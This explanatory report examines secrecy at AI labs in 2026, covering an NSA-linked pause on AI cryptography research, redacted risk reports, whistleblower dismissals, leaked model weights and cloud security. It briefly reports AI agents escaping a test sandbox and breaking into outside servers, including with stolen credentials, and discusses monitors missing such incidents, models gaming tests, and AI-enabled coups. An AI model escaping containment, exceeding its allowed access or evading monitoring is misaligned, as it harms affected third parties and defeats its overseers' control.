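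| 30 November | The press reports a pause at OpenAI | Press report |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) urges an immediate move to newer encryption | Public announcement |
| 3 December | The press reports that the NSA asked for the pauses | Unnamed sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | Joint statement |
| 6 December | The press reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for this research | Two unnamed sources |
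| 8 December | The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause | NSA |

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the findings and said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had also tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to stop both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause or name the affected algorithms.

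Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat.

Accounts of the pause come from unnamed sources. Two of them said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) was less sure that all three had complied. VandeHei reported that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

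The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine further cryptography research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. This would amount to a compartment that a government body helped run. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that story and an earlier one from The Information, which reported that Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, told staff in mid-November not to use the company's models on mathematics that might defeat encryption.

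On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Some restraint probably existed, since several news organisations had reported one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said publicly that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. It is much less certain whether the NSA asked or insisted, and what exactly it wanted the labs to stop.

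The labs kept the most dangerous information secret. Talks that began in the summer stayed out of the press until the end of November, and the methods were still unpublished in early December. The labs had less success hiding that the work existed, and the pause may have helped reveal it. To stop a large research staff from working on a problem, a manager has to tell them what the problem is, so an instruction like Chen's would have reached many people outside any compartment. The first press report appeared about two weeks later.

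Once people knew there was a secret, they started guessing, and rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA, which protects websites, banking and email. Faisal cites a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the findings said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the widely used version. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell below $52,000 that week. A short official statement listing the systems that were safe might have calmed people sooner, but each system listed would have narrowed an attacker's search.

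### Independent rediscovery

A compartment can't stop someone outside it from having the same idea. Two labs separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that others could too. This evidence is limited, because the labs did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Their researchers also read the same papers and use similar models, so two discoveries in America do not prove that a third will soon follow elsewhere.

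Governments have lost cryptographic secrets to independent rediscovery before. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the essentials of RSA in 1973. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found the method in 1977 and made it public, but GCHQ did not acknowledge Cocks's work until 1997. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, stayed secret much longer. IBM's designers knew about it by 1974 and kept quiet at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it about 16 years later.

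The risk of rediscovery can be added to the earlier leak formula. Suppose that m outside groups are looking for the result, and that each would take T years on average, with the same chance of success at every moment. If n insiders each have a yearly probability p of leaking it, the chance that the secret survives for t years is

(1 − p)^(nt) × e^(−mt/T)

Suppose each insider has a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, and one rival would need two years on average to discover it independently. With 1,000 insiders, the secret has a 22% chance of lasting a year. Cutting the list to 50 raises this to 58%, but cutting it to 10 raises it only to 60%, because the rival then accounts for nearly all the risk. With five such rivals, the chance is about 8% even with 10 insiders. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a lab gains little by shrinking a list that is already short.

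AI probably reduces T. An organisation with a model as good as Mythos Preview could repeat a search like Anthropic's for about $100,000, without employing a leading cryptographer. Publicity shortens the search further, since people will spend more looking for a flaw when they know one exists.

Secrecy can still be worthwhile if it lasts long enough for defenders to replace the weak algorithms. Many organisations will need longer to do this than Anthropic and OpenAI, so six months of secrecy would protect the labs better than it would protect a small hospital.

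### Security clearances

Under the proposals that Reuters described, people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see significant findings first, and commercial users would face limits on using AI to search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. The US government often requires clearances for company staff who do sensitive work for it, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

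A security clearance is a government's judgement that it can trust someone with classified information. Background investigators first examine the person's finances, criminal record and foreign ties, and the holder must later report certain foreign contacts and travel. Holders may see a particular secret only if they also need it for their work, so a lab with cleared staff would still have compartments.

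Ding's case is a fair argument for vetting. Google did not know about his two Chinese companies, and clearance rules would have required him to report such ties. He could have lied, but lying to federal investigators is itself a crime, so prosecutors could have charged him before he took anything. The NSA could also tell cleared researchers which weaknesses it knew about and which foreign agencies were targeting their lab. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the labs' work, which the labs now protect by their own rules.

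The most immediate objection concerns foreign staff. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, but clearances generally go to citizens, so the companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for Americans. A Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it. Those researchers would still remember it, and some might take jobs abroad. Excluding them would also leave a lab with fewer people able to judge whether a finding was dangerous.

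Another objection is lost time. One source said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because a lab that stops cryptography research can still improve its models. The loss to defenders may matter more, because research that breaks one algorithm also helps establish which replacements are sound. A clearance requirement would delay that research further, since background investigations often take months.

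The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The US government tried to control encryption software in the 1990s and eventually gave up, which supports his view. But many people already had that software and could copy it, whereas only a few labs have the 2026 findings. Soghoian is right that a permanent monopoly is impossible, but a delay of several months is more realistic, and the government could justify it if it used the time to get weak algorithms replaced.

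If the NSA gets a first look at AI findings, it might not use the time to get flaws fixed, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them and could benefit from a flaw that stays unfixed. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for years and used it for spying. It warned Microsoft only in early 2017, after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a fix that March, but many organisations had not installed it when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. Criminals and hostile states then used the tool in attacks around the world, including the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. Any first look should therefore come with a deadline for warning the people who depend on the broken system.

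Clearances also fail to stop some leaks. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance as an NSA contractor when he gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents in 2013, including those on PRISM. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects with an online chat group for months before his arrest in April 2023. His superiors had earlier caught him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop, but he kept his access. Both men could reach many documents because they looked after the computer systems that held them. A lab that counts the people inside a compartment should therefore include the administrators of its file servers and chat system.

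## Restricting who sees evaluation results

Compartments work better for research methods than for evaluation results, because executives, security staff and outsiders all need the results to judge the risk. Labs therefore remove some of the detail before passing results on.

### From the test team to the public

A risk report is a company's own assessment of how much harm its models could do and how well its safeguards would prevent it. Anthropic published one, its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), in redacted form on 14 August. It covers the risks, as of 15 July, that models would sabotage the company's work, automate AI research or help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

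Evaluation results start out as transcripts, full records of what a model read, wrote and did during a test. Nobody can read them all, so most of the detail is lost before anyone redacts anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found the three break-ins to real systems that it disclosed that month. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth break-in in August, in a set of transcripts the search had missed, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious. An executive who read a summary in July would have learned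 of only three incidents, even though nobody was hiding the fourth.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, specialists draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether the models can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees appoint some of the directors. Passing on the criticisms is a good idea because a finished report tends to understate disagreements among its writers. But the board normally receives them after the decision has been made. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

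| Who | What they receive | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test team | Transcripts, scores and methods | Nothing |
| Chief executive, board and Trust | Full report and internal criticisms | Most transcripts |
| At least 200 employees | Full report | Most transcripts |
| All staff with regular clearance | Lightly redacted report | The most sensitive passages |
| Outside reviewers, if Anthropic uses them | Full report, except where the law or Anthropic's legal rights prevent it | Most transcripts |
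| Public | Redacted report | Trade secrets, details that could help someone cause harm, personal information and legally restricted material |

Governments mostly learn of results in other ways. They run their own tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5, and labs brief them on urgent findings such as the cryptography flaws. California also requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

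Anthropic discloses each redaction in the public version and tries to give a brief reason for it, but readers can't tell when the company has left something out without marking it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on unpublished evidence that it had omitted rather than redacted, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR saw additional private material and still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, but METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included the missing evidence.

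In the public version of the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, and it gave itself a worse safety rating than in February, as The Next Web reported. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company's candour, presuming that it had not silently omitted the worst, which the public has no way to check.

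### Why labs withhold results

A detailed result can save an attacker a lot of work. Testers might spend 200 hours finding one prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If the lab reports only that its safeguards failed once in 200 hours of testing, an attacker learns that they can be bypassed, but if it publishes the prompt, the attacker can use it immediately. Even a list of failed prompts would help, because the attacker could skip them.

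Results can also help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential details that might help rival labs move faster. A rival that knew which research tasks Anthropic had handed to AI, and how well that had worked, would know where to spend its money. A rival that learned it was far behind might also cut its safety testing to catch up.

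Labs have another reason to keep the test questions from the people who train models. If the questions get into the training data, a model can score well without being any safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game tests of their behaviour. A barrier between testers and trainers makes the results more trustworthy, which benefits the public as well as the company.

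These are good reasons to withhold prompts, training details and test questions, but much weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a model failed a test. A lab could still cite them to hide embarrassing failures, and someone who sees only the redacted version could not tell whether it had.

### How redactions can mislead

METR's October 2026 review of the August report shows how much the withheld material can matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate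 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an outsider who read everything published would therefore have viewed the monitoring too favourably.

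Redacting evaluation results can make a lab's monitoring look more reliable than it is, even if the lab doesn't intend to deceive anyone. An attacker learns much more from how a model evaded monitoring than from how one was caught, so a lab that redacts purely for security will remove more failures than successes. Suppose the monitoring catches 70 of 100 incidents, and the lab describes every catch but withholds 20 of the 30 misses. Readers see 70 catches in 80 incidents and conclude that the monitoring works about 88% of the time, not 70%. The lab could correct this impression by publishing the total numbers of catches and misses, which would reveal very little to an attacker.

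METR's October review was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. METR had much more access for the assessment it published in November, and Anthropic redacted far more. This is probably hard to avoid, since an evaluator who sees more secrets will base more of its conclusions on them.

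Alongside that assessment, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence in its wider assessment had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have read that evidence differently if they had been able to see it.

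Employees have the same difficulty, because they can't object to a result they have never seen. Anthropic shows the full report to at least 200 of them, which raises the chance of a leak but also the chance that someone will notice a misleading redaction. The leak formula works for both, with p as the chance that one reader leaks or the chance that one reader objects. If each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking the report in a year, the risk is 1% with 10 readers and 18% with 200. If each has a 2% chance of spotting and reporting a misleading redaction, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 10 readers and 98% with 200. The rates are illustrative, and the second is optimistic because 200 colleagues may all assume that someone else will speak up. Still, the wider readership looks worth the risk for a document that contains no usable instructions for an attack.

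### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

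The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

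OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the researchers had shared or which rule they had broken.

Parts of both accounts could be true. A researcher whose job is to talk to METR can still send it something without permission, and OpenAI may also have applied a vague rule more strictly to people who were making trouble. Outsiders can't tell what happened without seeing the messages and the rule. Either way, the vagueness does damage, because OpenAI's remaining staff don't know what they are allowed to tell an evaluator. In their letter, the three said they feared that communications about the firing had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". OpenAI could have eased this fear by publishing its rules for contact with METR,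 without revealing anything the researchers had shared.

### Powerful models that few people know about

Complaints about secrecy at OpenAI go back further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work as well as people can. He also said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

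Kokotajlo argued more broadly in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that a lab close to AGI might well keep its best models to itself and use them to speed up its research, while only a small group of insiders knew what the models could do. He thought this secrecy would make people more likely to lose control of AI, because a few safety researchers in a hurry would have to find problems that the whole scientific community could otherwise help with. It would also let the lab's leaders gain enormous power before the public knew there was anything to object to.

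*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines the danger to political freedom in more detail. A person who wants to seize power has always needed help from soldiers, officials and others, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that could replace these people would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that is loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into widely used AI, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful AI. Keeping evaluation results secret makes the last of these easier, because people can't demand limits on a capability they don't know about.

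AI could also make such a secret easier to keep. If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, cutting a project from 1,000 staff to 20 by having AI do most of the work would reduce the yearly chance of a leak from 63% to about 2%.

One reply to these arguments is that openness would speed up a race. A lab that announced a breakthrough would encourage competitors and foreign governments to copy it, and some of them might be less careful. This is a good reason not to publish training methods, but a weaker reason to hide what a model can do, since rivals will usually find out when the lab releases the model, and the public would like to know sooner.

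Another reply is that no lab is far enough ahead to seize power, because competitors that are only a few months behind will soon have similar models. That may well be true today, but Davidson and colleagues worry about a period when AI automates AI research and a lead of a few months becomes much more valuable. The first lab to reach this period will also have the best evidence, in its own evaluation results, that the period has begun.

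A lab could share its evaluation results only with the government. That would help guard against a reckless company, but Davidson and colleagues also consider coups by heads of state, who could use secret AI capabilities against their opponents. Sharing the results with several institutions that can check one another, such as a regulator and a legislature, would be safer than sharing them with one leader's office.

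Anthropic has committed to disclosing some unreleased models. If it decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It revealed an unreleased model called Model 2 in the August report. The commitment is a useful protection against secret development, but it depends on Anthropic recognising and admitting that the risk has risen.

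### Sharing conclusions without the details

The simplest compromise is to publish the conclusion of a test but not the method. METR's November assessment came close to this, because METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk while Anthropic removed much of the evidence. Attackers and rivals learn little from such a summary. It also lets the public know that powerful models exist, which partly addresses Kokotajlo's concern. But a lab can hide a bad result by publishing a falsely reassuring conclusion, and people who haven't seen the evidence have no way to challenge it.

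Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, would go further and have evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they could check its judgement and tell a rigorous evaluator from one that was too friendly to the company. Safety staff would also benefit, because they learn how other labs train and monitor their models mainly from public documents. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some trade secrets. But evidence about how AI speeds up research is both relevant to safety and commercially valuable, and Anthropic redacted this subject most heavily.

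A lab can also give a small oversight group access to everything. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) argued that the company could not publish all its safety information, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets such as training details. Instead, Anthropic would give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their reasoning. This keeps the details from attackers and makes it harder to hide a bad result. Protection against a secret concentration of power also depends on what the group can do with its knowledge. If its members answer to the chief executive and can't publish anything, the secret is still confined to a handful of people.

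Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a model can automate the work of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the redactions also prevent an outside researcher from judging the company's conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the first condition as a very high bar. Anthropic's own leaders or the Trust judge whether the second is met. Anthropic partly closed this gap in April 2026 by giving the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewer.

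Someone who has read the full text can also check whether the redactions are appropriate. Anthropic (2025) asked METR and an internal team of critics to do this for a pilot risk report, and showed both the removed passages. METR did similar work for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR also listed what it had taken out of its own evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's Lucas Sato, the removed material included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances, and none of it affected the conclusions.

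Reviewed redactions are probably the best of these compromises, because the public learns whether the missing text matters without learning what it contains. In November 2026 METR was free to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Such a review would expose a lab that redacted a bad result on the pretext of security. But reviewers can only assess material they have seen, so a lab could still hide the worst evidence by leaving it out of the full report as well. METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

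Employees are better placed to notice an omission, since some of them ran the tests, but they need somewhere to report it. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously to more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on reports, including unfounded ones. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These measures give attackers no information and provide some protection against an executive who wants to bury a result. Compartments can undermine that protection if they limit knowledge of a problem to the people who caused it.

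OpenAI has similar channels. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) bans retaliation and provides an anonymous line. The compliance team reviews safety concerns with the help of specialists and can refer them to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. The team can also conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter, and OpenAI does not treat the process as a formal investigation. A researcher could therefore hear that the review was over without learning whether any decision had changed.

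Under the same policy, staff may take concerns to an "outside authority" without telling OpenAI first. OpenAI's examples are regulators, law enforcement agencies and legislatures. METR is none of these, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. So a researcher who took a safety concern to California's attorney general would have clear protection, but could lose their job for sending the same information to METR without permission, even though METR might understand it much more quickly. OpenAI could fix this by naming the evaluators it works with as approved recipients and specifying what staff may send them.

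## Contractors, cloud providers and other partners

METR is one of many outsiders with access to AI labs' systems or information. Labs also rent computers from cloud companies, hire contractors to write and grade training data, invite selected customers to try models early, and give governments access for testing. The harm an outsider could do depends largely on whether they can access the weights, the running model or only documents about it.

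### What partners can reach

| Outsider | Weights | Running model | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Yes, on their machines, though few staff have permission to read them | Yes, and they resell it | Technical details needed to host the model |
| Data and labelling contractors | No | Often, sometimes before release | Task instructions, which can reveal training methods |
| Early customers | Rarely | Yes | Guidance on using the model |
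| Outside evaluators | Rarely | Yes, often without safeguards | Sometimes internal reports and transcripts |
| Governments | Not normally | Yes | Briefings on urgent findings |

Cloud providers hold the most valuable asset, the model weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude from their own data centres and also develop competing models.

Contractors who grade a model's answers have to see those answers, so they often use models that aren't available to the public. Mercor, one company in this business, recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature to help produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Its files may therefore contain hints about how several competing labs train their models.

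Outside evaluators usually test a model's hacking skills with its cybersecurity safeguards off, which makes the evaluators' mistakes more dangerous. Anthropic reported that one evaluation partner had built the misconfigured tests that led to all four break-ins by Claude models, and that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

Governments may learn things from a model that its developer doesn't know. A US official said Anthropic's Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during a test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). The Pentagon was also using Mythos to find and fix flaws across the government, even while it was trying to stop using Anthropic's products (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*).

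### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a programme that gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company kept the model from everyone else because it was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix as many as possible before attackers had a similar model. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

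Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, joined at the launch. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could query the model through Anthropic or the three big cloud providers, but they did not get its weights.

A few uninvited people were using Mythos Preview the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026). The story relied on an unnamed person and on documents Bloomberg's reporters had seen. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. This is fairly good evidence that the group had access, but most of the details depend on the unnamed person.

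That source said the users belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. One of the users had permission to use Anthropic's models for contract evaluation work. According to Bloomberg's longer account, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group guessed the new model's online location from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. Some of the details they needed had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor.

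Mercor had confirmed that breach only days before the Glasswing announcement. Hackers had tampered with LiteLLM, a free software library that Mercor used. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reported that the hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and that a Mercor spokesperson did not immediately respond to questions about the claim. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the hackers may have obtained details of how leading labs train their models. Contractors that serve several labs are efficient targets because a thief can steal from one contractor instead of breaking into each lab separately.

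Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. The company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* adds that the vendors in question help with model development. In these statements Anthropic did not confirm the date of the access, the link to Mercor or the source's claim that the group could also use many other unreleased models.

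Anthropic disclosed in August that contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This was probably the same episode that Bloomberg reported, since its story appeared two weeks after the launch. If so, Anthropic has confirmed the most important part of the report, that a contractor's permission for one job also gave access to a model the contractor was not supposed to use.

Anthropic's software should have checked on every request whether the person was allowed to use that model, instead of relying on a hidden location. An unauthorized person who guessed the location would then have received only an error message.

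Monitoring for misuse would not have helped much either. Bloomberg's source said the group avoided prompts about cybersecurity and asked for things like simple websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. A filter for dangerous requests would be unlikely to flag such prompts. To catch this group, Anthropic would have had to notice who was using the model.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the invited companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). An illustrative calculation supports his view. If 50 people at each of 51 organisations could use the model, and each had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 92%.

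But by Bloomberg's account, the leak came from a contractor whom Anthropic had never invited to use Mythos Preview, not from any of those thousands. Even a perfect list of Glasswing users would not have included the contractor. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. That is a guess, although a foreign intelligence agency could try to recruit a contractor.

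### Deciding whom to let in

Glasswing grew by about 150 organisations in early June 2026. The White House soon asked Anthropic to remove one of them, South Korea's largest mobile network, SK Telecom, over alleged ties to China, according to a Wired report cited in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Anthropic removed it immediately. SK Telecom denied the ties. It had only seven employees in China, but other companies in its parent group have large interests there.

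Accounts of the dispute differ. According to Financial News (2026), White House officials told the Washington Post that they had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then disclosed about 50 more but did not identify them for several days. The White House also said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning of the telecom company's access. In *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had removed the telecom company without any such threat.

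Both sides were arguing about a list of organisations, which is a crude way to control access. A bank names each outsider it brings inside a barrier, but "SK Telecom" on a list could mean one security engineer or a department of 300. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing members into a new scheme with three tiers of access, and security teams apply for a tier based on the work they do. This is an improvement because Anthropic can judge a team's needs more easily than a whole company's.

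### Weights leaked by authorised outsiders

Two earlier leaks did more lasting damage, because outsiders obtained the weights themselves. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and planned to release the weights gradually to researchers and partners. About a week later someone posted them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish discuss both leaks in a proposal for better security. They mention speculation that the LLaMA leak was deliberate, but offer no evidence for it.

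In January 2024 a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral appeared online under the name Miqu. Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies so that they could develop products. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but did not demand that the website hosting the file remove it.

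The copy was compressed to half a byte per weight, so its 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary USB stick. Strict egress limits on Mistral's own network would have made no difference, because the file was already on a customer's computers.

In all three cases, a lab gave someone legitimate access and then relied on that person, or their employer, to keep others out. The leakers were enthusiasts who wanted to try a new model or share it, and none seems to have worked for a foreign government or a criminal gang. A lab that prepares only for spies may overlook them. The labs learned of the leaks from outside. Two of the models appeared on public websites, and Anthropic got a tip.

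Anthropic could at least shut its intruders out, but Meta and Mistral could not withdraw their leaked files. If Meta and Mistral had let partners query their models instead of copying them, neither of those earlier leaks would have happened, and a partner who let somebody else in would have done less damage.

### Whether Anthropic's promises cover cloud companies

A lab cannot simply keep a model's weights away from its cloud providers, because the providers' machines need them to run the model. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against attackers including "corporate espionage teams". In November 2025, on the day Microsoft announced that it would join Amazon and Google in hosting Claude, a critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise.

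The critic pointed out that Claude is available in many regions of each cloud, so copies of its weights must be stored in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at a cloud company wanted the weights, a team there could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy to a machine it controlled. A skilled team with unlimited physical access to that machine could then probably extract the weights. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and its policy made no exception for teams at the companies that hosted its models.

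The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. The critic's main complaint was that Anthropic had made a specific promise and should either keep it or change it.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud but could not discuss particular partnerships. A colleague said instead that the scenario was out of scope, because Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard in May 2025. The critic objected that hardly anyone would take "insiders" to include another company's executives. If it did include them, the excluded group might number 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that the critic and others had assumed.

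The colleague explained that the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had it. However, the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and the colleague did not know why. Cloud staff who could reach the machines but had no permission to read the weights were not excluded, and the colleague had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them.

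This clarification makes Anthropic's promise stronger but harder to keep, because the defences have to work against someone with physical access to the machine. Another participant in the debate argued that the best cloud providers already have such defences. Amazon designs its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims.

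That is good evidence that a rogue technician would fail, but weaker evidence about the critic's scenario, in which the company that controls the hardware tampers with it. Anthropic has described a stronger arrangement, in which the weights stay encrypted until a chip proves that it is running approved software. The critic took this as a sign that ordinary data centres did not yet work this way.

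The critic was right about the wording. The danger of Microsoft, Google or Amazon stealing a model is probably small for now, because they would risk criminal charges and the trust of every cloud customer for something that would be out of date within a year. But if Anthropic's staff disagree about whom a promise covers, outsiders can't check whether the company has kept it.

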